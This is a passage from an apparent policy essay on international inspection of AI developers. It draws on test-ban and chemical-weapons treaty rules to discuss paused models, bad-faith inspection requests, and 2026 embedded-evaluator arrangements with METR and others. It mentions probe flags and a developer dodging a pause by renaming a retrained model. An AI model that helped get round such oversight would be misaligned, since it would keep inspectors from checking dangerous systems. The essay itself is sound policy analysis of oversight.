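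The company could also try to avoid the pause by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name. The new version could be safe, so the old pause should not automatically apply to it. But the body could prohibit its release until the company has repeated the tests that the earlier version failed.

### Requests made in bad faith

A government might request inspections to delay a competitor's product or learn how it works. Under the nuclear test ban treaty, the Executive Council can make a state pay for the preparations if its request was frivolous or abusive. It can also suspend that state's right to request inspections or sit on the Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Executive Council can consider making a state bear some of the costs of an abusive request.

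Severe penalties might also discourage honest governments, particularly if they fear an inspection will find nothing. If a score starts the process automatically, this problem is reduced because no government has to make the first accusation. Governments will also argue about the choice of probe and threshold before any case begins, when it is less clear whom the choice will hurt.

The test ban also protects states from harassment by letting them refuse a second inspection while one is under way. Applied to AI, this rule would let a country with five leading developers use an inspection of one to delay inspections of the other four. A separate limit for each company would offer similar protection without this weakness.

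### Outside assessors in 2026

Some outsiders already have the kind of access that replication and testing would need. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had received access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

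In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements in mid-November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation has its own agreed area of work. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These agreements could give assessors useful practice with the first two steps. Seth and Sankarapu recommend adding probes and causal tests to existing voluntary access arrangements before governments make them compulsory. Assessors could learn, for instance, how often a flag survives replication and what other access they need to explain it.

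An inspecting body would need more independence from the developer. Under the test ban, the inspected state has 48 hours to comment on a draft report and identify information it considers irrelevant and confidential. The Director-General decides what to change, attaches the state's comments and promptly sends the report to every member. Delayed publication could be much more serious under the graded rule, because a pause may expire after 60 days.

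Voluntary access also depends on the company, which could decline to renew the arrangement if it expected a damaging report. A contract with a company also cannot give an assessor authority over a state. If METR or Apollo Research found a flag like the one in the running case, they could report it, but no international body yet has the power to order the next test.
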